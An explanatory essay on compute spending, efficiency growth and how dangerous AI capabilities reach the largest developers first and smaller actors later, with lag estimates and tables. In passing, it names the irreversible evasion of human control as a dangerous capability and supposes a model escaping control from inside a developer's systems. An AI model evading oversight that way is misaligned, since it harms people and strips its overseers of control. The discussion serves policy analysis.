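# Why the largest AI developers reach dangerous capabilities first, and how those capabilities spread to smaller actors

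## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The developers that spend the most on computing power will usually be the first to train AI models with dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Actors with smaller budgets gain the same abilities as training gets cheaper and as people publish, copy or steal finished models. By then, the leaders have moved on to new abilities.

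*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the claim that the largest developers reach dangerous capabilities first and smaller actors reach them later. If a few companies reliably reach each dangerous capability before everyone else, governments know whom to watch and defenders get some time to prepare. Events in 2026 roughly followed this pattern. In April, the AI company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws, alongside partners that *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) lists as including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Later, GLM-5.3, a model with some of the same skill, became a free download. But a small specialised model might reach a dangerous capability before the largest developers do, and a company can have a dangerous model for months without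 knowing it.

### Compute, performance and capability

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. A program feeds the model data, such as text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. The program repeats this a great many times, and the total number of arithmetic operations it uses is called training compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run for which it gives a figure.

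Compute investment is the money an actor spends on training compute. The two quantities need separate names because the price of an operation keeps falling. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs at the frontier climb about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing performance each year since 2023. Multiply the two and the number of operations should grow about 5.2-fold a year. Epoch's own figure for leading language models is fivefold since 2020. (The periods do not quite match, so some of that agreement is luck.)

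Researchers also find better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Pilz and colleagues combine cheaper chips and better algorithms into one term, compute efficiency, which is how much model performance a given investment in compute buys. Rising efficiency helps small spenders reach existing levels of performance and large spenders reach new ones, and the whole claim depends on both effects.

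Performance here means a direct measure of a model, usually on the task its developer trained it for. For a language model, that is how far off its predictions are on text that was not in its training data. A capability is a kind of real task that the model can do, such as repairing a faulty program. Performance improves smoothly as compute increases, so developers can forecast it fairly well. Capabilities are harder to forecast, and Pilz and colleagues warn that they may emerge abruptly. A model that gets steadily better at predicting the next word may at some point become able to solve programming problems, and developers can tell little about when from the prediction error alone. Pilz and colleagues add that most of these thresholds are gradual on close inspection. For example, the ability to write coherent sentences developed quickly but continuously.

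A test score can measure either performance or capability, depending on what the model was built to do. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, measures performance when researchers use it to test a classifier they trained to label photographs. MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, is closer to a measure of capability, since nobody builds a language model just to sit exams.

A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if somebody misuses it or people lose control of the model. Pilz and colleagues name automated cyberattacks, help with designing biological weapons, targeted disinformation and the irreversible evasion of human control. They distinguish these from harms that models were already causing at the time, such as discriminatory text. Most dangerous capabilities also have legitimate uses. For example, the skill that finds a hole in a bank's software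 can also help the bank close it. Whether a capability does more harm than good once attackers and defenders both have it depends on which side it helps more, which is called the offence-defence balance.

Who can use a finished model depends on how its developer releases it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and has everyone else send requests to its service, so it can refuse a request or cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the parameters for anyone to download, run and change, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Nobody can recall the file afterwards. A person who could never pay for a training run may therefore still have a copy of a model that cost millions to train.

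### Who spends what

Pilz and colleagues sort actors by budget. Large compute investors spend enough on training compute to advance the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. Epoch AI counted five companies at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Training accounts for only part of this spending, which also covers answering customers' requests.

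The price of a single large training run is harder to determine, because companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training cost about $490 million, by multiplying an estimated 246 million hours of use of Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of around two dollars an hour. A second calculation, based on the wear on purchased chips plus the electricity bill, gave the same answer. But both calculations use the same count of chip-hours, which comes largely from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

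Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the largest runs have probably become more expensive since. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. But the chart covers only models whose costs Epoch has estimated. If spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would cost a little over three billion dollars, though this extrapolates a trend and doesn't estimate the cost of any actual run. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would pass one billion dollars by 2027.

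Secondary actors have substantial training budgets but follow the frontier rather than advance it. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (the maker of the GLM models), are good examples because they had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these disclosures with an estimate for OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 by that estimate, roughly 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

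Most of this money goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs account for about 10% of the spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, with wide error bars. On these estimates, the two Chinese companies each spend a few tens of millions of dollars a year on final runs, spread over several models.

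"The developer that spends the most" can mean the one with the largest single training run or the one that spends the most on development overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute on the final training run of GPT-5 than on that of the older GPT-4.5. That same year, OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. A ranking by single runs would have shown the company falling behind its own earlier position. Total development spending is the better guide to who is likely to be at the frontier, although the published figures for individual models mostly describe final runs.

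Compute-limited actors are individuals, small groups and academic teams, such as a university laboratory that trains its own model to sort documents. *AI's Never Just One Thing* gives examples of models that such a team can afford to train. Models like BERT, which turns text into a form that other programs can search and compare, and CLIP, which links images to text, were often among the largest of their kind when they came out and are still widely used. Training one with today's resources would cost at most a few thousand dollars, while Grok 4 cost roughly a hundred thousand times as much. These models also illustrate the claim on a small scale, since they were once near the front of the field and now fit a student's research budget.

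### From data to compute

The argument began with data. Around 2020, much of the debate about who would lead in AI focused on who had the most data. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, had argued that China had an advantage partly because, past a certain level of computing power and talent, the quantity of data decides how accurate an algorithm becomes. On that view, a method that learns from less data should threaten the companies that have the most.

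Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) tested that intuition in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* and found it only partly right. They assumed that performance always rises with more data, but with diminishing returns after some point. A better learning method lets a newcomer match the incumbent's previous performance, but the incumbent also improves by applying the same method to its larger store of data. As long as all firms have the same algorithms and keep the data they had, their ranking by performance does not change.

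Tucker and colleagues went further and argued that the large firm may gain more from the improvement. A 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users. A self-driving car has little value as a mass product until it meets some standard of reliability, and a better method may allow only the few firms with the most resources to meet it. They contrasted these cases with tasks that have a performance ceiling, a level beyond which better performance no longer makes a model more useful. Followers can catch up on those tasks. They did not determine which effect is larger overall.

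Tucker and colleagues discussed misuse only briefly. If more actors can reach a given capability, it is more likely that one of them is malicious. Their example was the deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person. A method that needs thousands of hours of footage threatens few people, but by 2019 one system could work from as few as 32 frames. Defenders gain access too, so the paper did not predict whether misuse would rise on balance. It also did not claim that the largest firms would meet dangers first. Its closing list of open questions included what would happen if the returns to computing power changed instead.

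Pilz and colleagues, who credit Tucker and colleagues with many of the ideas, asked how the distribution of capabilities, particularly dangerous ones, changes as the cost of training a model to a given performance keeps falling. Their argument has two premises. The first, taken from the data paper, is that actors who spend more stay ahead in performance even while everyone improves. The second, which is new, is that most dangerous capabilities require high performance. If both hold, the biggest spenders reach most dangerous capabilities first.

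The second premise is easier to challenge than the first because it is a judgement about what future models will need. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they allow that a narrow model which predicts how viral proteins interact with a host might help a weapon-maker while using little compute. Their paper is also entirely theoretical. It makes no claim about the actual slopes of its curves, so it predicts an order of events but no dates. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes a "short window" before many groups with fewer resources catch up, but does not estimate its length. Pilz and colleagues published the full paper, with the same central finding, in April 2025 in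 the proceedings of AAAI, a large academic conference on AI.

### Having, noticing and doing harm

"First" can mean first to have a capability, first to notice it, or first to do harm with it. An actor has a capability once it holds a model that can do the task, even if nobody has tried. People notice the capability by testing for it or by chance. Doing harm requires access to the model, a motive (or an accident), and anything else the task requires.

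Pilz and colleagues use "discover" both for having a capability and for noticing it, which makes their claim sound stronger than their model allows. The model shows which budget first buys enough performance for a capability, but it doesn't cover whether the developer notices that capability. They are more cautious about noticing, and say that without rigorous testing a developer may miss some of its AI model's capabilities. These may come to light only after wide release, when malicious users are among the people experimenting with the model.

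Suppose a large developer finishes a model in January that can take over hospital networks. The staff test it for biological risks but not for this. In March a customer with a grudge tries it, and it works. The developer had the capability first, but the customer was the first to notice it and the first in a position to do harm, without having trained anything. Now suppose instead that the staff had found the problem in February and blocked such requests. The models would have been trained in the same order, but the first outsider able to do harm might then be whoever downloads a comparable open-weight model a year later.

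Causing harm can require more than compute. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs laboratory equipment and DNA as well as advice, so Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling those supplies even if the knowledge becomes widely available. By contrast, a model that escapes human control could do damage from inside the leading developer's own systems before any other actor had a comparable model.

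The distinction also affects how much warning anyone gets. The lag is the time between a leader having a capability and a given follower having it. Defenders can use only the part of the lag that remains after somebody has noticed the capability and told them. Heim and Pilz call the useful interval the "critical period", but they give it three different starting points. In one passage of their summary it begins when a large investor develops the capability, and in another when the investor discovers it. In the conclusion of the longer paper it begins when the developer discloses what it has found, which is the date that matters to a hospital or a government outside the company.

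## How spending becomes capability, and why the order persists

How long the lag lasts depends on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls. Pilz and colleagues describe that fall with a small mathematical model. In it, one actor's training budget buys operations, the operations produce performance, and both steps become more productive over time.

### From dollars to performance

An actor invests i dollars in training compute. At the prices of the day, the money buys b operations:

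b = f_h(i)

The h stands for hardware. By Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, a dollar bought roughly 10^18 operations.

The operations then produce a model with performance p:

p = f_a(b)

The a stands for algorithms, and a better training method gives a higher p for the same b. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this curve for language models. The error in predicting text follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. Adding compute always lowers the error, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

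Putting the first equation into the second gives the whole chain:

p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_c is compute efficiency, which rises over time. With the year as a superscript, f_c^(t+1)(i) > f_c^t(i) for any budget i, so a million dollars buys a better model next year than it does today.

The equations leave out data and people. Pilz and colleagues assume that every actor has enough training data, and they warn that compute alone doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because very large training runs also require skilled researchers. A newcomer could therefore outspend every other developer and still not build the most capable model.

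### One curve, read in two directions

On a graph of performance against investment, f_c is a rising curve. A year later, the curve has shifted up and to the left. The leftward shift means that the same performance costs less. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, since more actors can afford a given level of performance. The upward shift means that the same money buys more performance. This is the performance effect, and it applies to every budget, including the largest.

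A rising curve that moves left also moves up, so the two effects are one movement measured along two axes. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, illustrates both. It cost at least $4.6 million to train, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. That is the access effect. The performance effect shows up in a comparison from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an overview that Anson Ho wrote in February 2026. OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b took about as many training operations as GPT-3 and scores far higher on the MMLU exam questions. (This comparison holds operations fixed rather than dollars, so it leaves out the gain from cheaper chips.)

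The leader reaches any given level of performance first because the curve rises with spending. Suppose the leader spends i_L and the follower spends a smaller amount, i_F. Both actors are on the same curve in any given year, so f_c^t(i_L) > f_c^t(i_F). Faster progress brings both arrival dates forward and shortens the gap between them, but it can't change their order.

This argument needs both actors to be on the same curve, which is one of three simplifying assumptions that Pilz and colleagues make:

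1. Each actor's compute investment stays constant over time.
2. All actors have equal access to improvements in efficiency.
3. Actors can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves.

The order can survive without the first and third assumptions. If budgets change but keep their ranking, the dates move and the leader still comes first. If a follower can download a finished model, it may get the capability much sooner, though still after the developer that trained it. The order depends more on the second assumption, because a follower with a sufficiently better method would get more capability than the leader from the same spending, and could pass a threshold first with less money. If the leaders instead kept the best methods to themselves, the order would be stronger.

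### How smooth performance can produce a sudden capability

The equations stop at performance, but the danger lies in what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues bridge the gap by assuming that a model gains a "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, gives a compact version of the same idea. A model's attempts at a task have an underlying score Z, which varies from attempt to attempt, and an attempt succeeds only if Z exceeds a threshold τ. The success rate is then

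A = P(Z > τ)

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 5. A model with an average score of 1 almost never succeeds. At an average of 3 it succeeds about 2% of the time, at 5 half the time, and at 7 about 98% of the time. The average rises by 2 at each step, but anyone who looks only at the success rate sees almost no change at first and then a jump.

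Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether capabilities improve this smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that language models' overall prediction error fell smoothly, while particular skills appeared abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day.

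*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One case shows how easily people can mistake a threshold for a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, roughly eight times as many as GPT-3.

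Wei and colleagues also noticed a weakness in their own evidence. On six of the tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer was already improving at sizes where their accuracy looked like guesswork. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into a general objection. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then

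accuracy ≈ q^L

For a five-token answer, a per-token accuracy (q) of 0.5 gives a 3% chance of getting the whole answer right, 0.7 gives 17% and 0.9 gives 59%. As q improves steadily, accuracy on the whole answer stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

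This was a good reason to doubt that anything strange happens inside models at a particular size. It is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities, because many of them are also all-or-nothing. Suppose an intrusion into a company's network takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 70% of the time succeeds about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. To the victim, the capability appears suddenly, even if an engineer measuring the success rate of each step could have seen it coming.

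Later work found that some jumps remain under finer measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores rose from the start as the prediction error fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems, the models only guessed until their error fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The exam questions showed the same turning point when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the right choice.

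Du and colleagues also found that models with the same error did about equally well on the tests, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. This supports Pilz and colleagues' assumption that compute affects capability through performance. But Du and colleagues kept the data and the basic model design fixed, so their value of 2.2 can't be applied to another developer's models.

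Luck also plays a part. Every training run starts from random numbers, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when only those numbers change in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers 80 times to different random values, and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news and exam questions. With one such mixture, the copies split into two groups. One group failed to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. When Zhao and colleagues repeated this with a model three times as large, all the copies scored around or above the guessing level. The split in the smaller model persisted under a continuous metric. On this account, the jump in any single run is real, and the chance that a run makes the jump rises smoothly with model size.

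Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied small language models of five sizes, with ten separately trained copies of each. Some of the smallest copies never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten copies at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The ability appeared when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When they copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the ability appeared, it gained most of the ability at once.

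If this carries over to the frontier, the slightly smaller of two similar training runs may reach a capability first by luck. A tenfold difference in size makes that much less likely. The evidence comes from small models and partly retrained ones, because repeating large training runs many times is prohibitively expensive, as Zhao and colleagues note.

Forecasting has improved as well. In 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* contrasted the well-established laws for prediction error with a much less conclusive literature on specific capabilities. A capability is hard to forecast when small models all score zero, because there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier in measured amounts, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models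 then score above zero, and their scores rise predictably with both the size of the hint and the size of the model. van Adrichem and colleagues use these two trends to estimate how a much larger model will score without a hint.

In one trial, researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict how a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times more, would do on school mathematics problems. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. A developer could use it to predict a dangerous capability before paying for the large run. The developer would first need a test for that capability, and usually a set of worked solutions, so the method offers little help with a danger nobody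 has thought of.

### The length of the lag

Once a capability has a threshold, the model can also predict how long a follower has to wait to reach it. The prediction uses effective compute, which is an actor's compute investment multiplied by efficiency at the time. If efficiency rises from 1 to 4 over a year, a budget of $100 million gives 100 units of effective compute at the start and 400 at the end. This assumes that an efficiency gain multiplies every budget by the same factor, which is a stronger assumption than the one behind the argument about order.

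Suppose a capability requires E units, and the leader has just reached it with a budget R times the follower's. The follower then has E/R units and must grow R-fold. If its effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it has grown by G^T after T years. Setting G^T equal to R gives

T = ln R / ln G

G includes growth in the follower's own budget as well as gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The leader's spending matters only until the leader reaches the capability. Spending ten times as much the following year does not delay the follower in reaching that capability.

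Because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between budgets, a hundredfold gap gives a lag only twice as long as a tenfold gap. A smaller actor is therefore closer behind than the difference in money suggests.

In an invented example, three actors spend $1,000 million, $100 million and $10 million a year on training compute, and efficiency grows fourfold a year. One unit of effective compute is what $1 million buys at the starting efficiency. Capability X needs 4,000 units, and a more dangerous capability Y needs 32,000. The leader starts with 1,000 units, so it reaches X after one year. The second actor starts with 100 units and needs 40 times as many, which takes ln 40 / ln 4 = 2.66 years. The table shows when each actor reaches each capability, in years from the start, with an extra row for a leader whose spending triples every year.

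| Actor | Starting budget | Reaches X | Reaches Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, constant spending | $1,000 million | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Leader, spending triples yearly | $1,000 million | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| Second actor | $100 million | 2.66 | 4.16 |
| Third actor | $10 million | 4.32 | 5.82 |

With constant spending, the second actor is 1.66 years behind the leader in reaching X, and the third actor is another 1.66 years behind. By the time the second actor has X, the leader has had Y for about two months. This matches an illustration by Heim and Pilz, in which a small company reaches a dangerous capability when the largest developer already has a more dangerous one.

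The leader reaches Y before the second actor reaches X because Y needs only eight times as much effective compute as X, while the leader has ten times the second actor's budget. If Y needed twelve times as much as X, the second actor would reach X before the leader reached Y. In general, with constant budgets, the leader reaches the next capability before the follower reaches the current one only if the ratio between the two capabilities' compute requirements is smaller than the ratio between the two budgets.

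Growing budgets make that condition much easier to meet. When the leader's spending triples each year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and it reaches X after 0.56 years and Y after 1.39. The second actor still reaches X after 2.66 years, but its lag on X grows from 1.66 to 2.10 years because the leader gets there earlier.

Tripling is a realistic rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed OpenAI's compute spending as tripling each year and Anthropic's as quadrupling, though these figures cover all computing, not just training.

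### How fast efficiency improves

The example's fourfold growth in efficiency is close to what one early case suggests. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware and algorithms together therefore cut the cost by a factor of at least 3.8 a year. Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies a yearly factor of a little over three.

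The rate of hardware improvement is fairly well known. Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the computing performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3-fold. Epoch AI's newer figure, for the period since 2023, is 1.49-fold.

Algorithms improve faster, and estimates of how much faster vary widely. Early measurements came from image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later study, with data up to 2022, found that compute requirements halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. For language models, the usual figure became threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements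 About AI Development* calculates that, at that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 two years later.

A common estimate is still that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, but several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, finds a fall of about sixfold a year. When it considers only the models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. Ho's overview for Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That guess includes the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a reasoning assistant, and Ho says it could change from one day to the next.

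*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives a still higher estimate. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the record fell. This is close to what a follower wants to know, but there are few models at each level, so a single pair can distort the result. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that gain implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post thought 60-fold was too high for catching up, and threefold too low because it omits later training and distillation (training a model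 on the outputs of a stronger one).

Distillation makes these estimates hard to interpret. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities using 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. A follower that distils a leader's model may therefore look very efficient, even though its method depends on the leader having trained that model first.

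Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations in small experiments and extrapolated to larger models. Ho puts the result at 2.23-fold a year at a scale of 10^23 operations. Neither figure includes the benefit of better training data, which Ho suspects accounts for much of the total.

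The next table shows how much the choice of estimate changes the lag between two actors whose budgets differ tenfold and stay constant. Each lag comes from applying the formula to one of the rates combined with Epoch AI's 1.49-fold rate for hardware.

| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic improvement per year | Implied lag for a tenfold budget gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.7 years |
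| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23-fold | 1.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 0.9 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.5 years |

The highest algorithmic rate is almost 40 times the lowest, but the longest lag is only about five times the shortest, because the formula uses logarithms. A larger budget gap would lengthen every lag in the table by the same proportion. For the 35-fold gap between the research budgets of OpenAI and MiniMax, the lag rises from 0.9 to 1.3 years in Epoch AI's row and from 1.5 to 2.4 years in the row for Ho and colleagues.

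The cost of using a finished model is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. This helps people who rent a model or run a downloaded one, but it doesn't directly affect the cost of training one from scratch.

Plugging a single growth rate into the formula is risky because progress isn't steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If efficiency is now improving faster than its historical average, a formula based on that average overestimates the lags.

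The other finding works against small actors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as compute grows: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the design it replaced at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, likewise finds that the largest algorithmic advances give little benefit at small scale. The evidence is still thin, since the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stopped at 10^18 operations and the results beyond that are extrapolated. If the finding holds, efficiency gains are smaller for small budgets, so an actor with a small budget improves more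 slowly than the average rate suggests.

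## What widens or narrows the leaders' lead

A follower's lag is ln R / ln G for every capability only while its effective compute grows at the same rate as the leader's. Historically, the leaders' effective compute has grown faster, because they raise their spending faster and get some efficiency gains before anyone else or keep them to themselves. Diminishing returns are the main force that narrows their lead.

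### Budgets that grow at different rates

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, then drop that assumption. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the large compute investors accounted for most of the exponential growth. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, a 2.8-fold increase each year.

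Unequal growth makes the lag longer with each new capability. Let G_L be the yearly growth factor of the leader's effective compute, G_F the follower's, and R the ratio between them today. If the leader reaches a capability t years from now, the follower's lag on that capability is

T = ln R / ln G_F + t × (ln G_L / ln G_F − 1)

Suppose the leader triples its spending every year, the follower keeps its budget at a tenth of the leader's current spending, and efficiency grows fourfold a year for both. The follower will be 1.7 years behind on a capability that the leader reaches today, and 5.6 years behind on one that the leader reaches in five years. If the follower instead doubles its budget every year, the lags are 1.1 and 2.1 years. A follower can therefore stay fairly close without matching the leader's growth in spending, but only if its own budget grows.

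No developer can keep tripling its spending forever. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that revenue has to rise fast enough to justify the expense. So far it has, but if revenue growth fell short, the gap in compute could begin to shrink.

### Efficiency gains that followers don't get

The leading developers have become more secretive about their methods. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but its 2023 publication on GPT-4 contained almost none. Pilz and colleagues think that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, and to some extent through leaks and independent rediscovery.

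Secrecy slows the follower's growth. If hardware improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.5 years behind. If secrecy limits the follower's algorithmic gain to twofold a year, the lag rises to 2.1 years, and it keeps rising for later capabilities because the leader still gets the full threefold gain.

Other methods are public but work only at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it does little or even hurts at small scale but helps a great deal at large scale. The paper measures each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs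 half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more than the old one.

They used the published literature to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They classed both as compute-dependent. They estimated a gain of about 1.7 for each of two compute-independent methods.

They then ran their own experiments with nanoGPT, a small public reimplementation of GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps. They changed the method each time and compared the result with an unmodified version.

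| Method | What it changes | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | rescales values inside the network | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | how the model represents word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | how the chip moves data during the calculation | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three combined | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | shares parts of the attention calculation to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
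| Sparse attention | each token looks at only some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two attention methods at the bottom of the table, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent, were harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one. The researchers predicted this pattern, but the experiment never reached a scale at which either method clearly helped. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods also fell by half between the two sizes, so the label "independent" is somewhat too strong. The last column is inconsistent with the paper's definition of gain, under which both attention methods should score above 1 because they finished the larger run with a lower loss than the plain model. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the exact values.

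Josephson, who worked on the study, estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in the historical record. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are at frontier scale. Josephson replies that what leading companies now call a "small" experiment might use a few hundred H100 chips, which is little compared with the training of GPT-4 but far more than an independent researcher can afford.

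Compute-dependent methods widen the leaders' lead over compute-limited actors more than their lead over secondary ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that did about as well or worse. According to Josephson, the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent. DeepSeek was large enough to use them, unlike most university laboratories.

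### Chips

Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips. Outsiders can rent some of this hardware, but Pilz and colleagues expect the companies' internal teams to get it earlier and pay less for it, so the same budget would buy those teams more computation.

For Chinese developers, chip supply can matter more than budget. Sanderson and colleagues cite DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, never money.

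### OpenAI's loss record

Pilz and colleagues mention another possible advantage in a footnote. If AI models become good enough to speed up research on chips and algorithms, the developers with the best models will improve their efficiency fastest, which could widen even a small lead.

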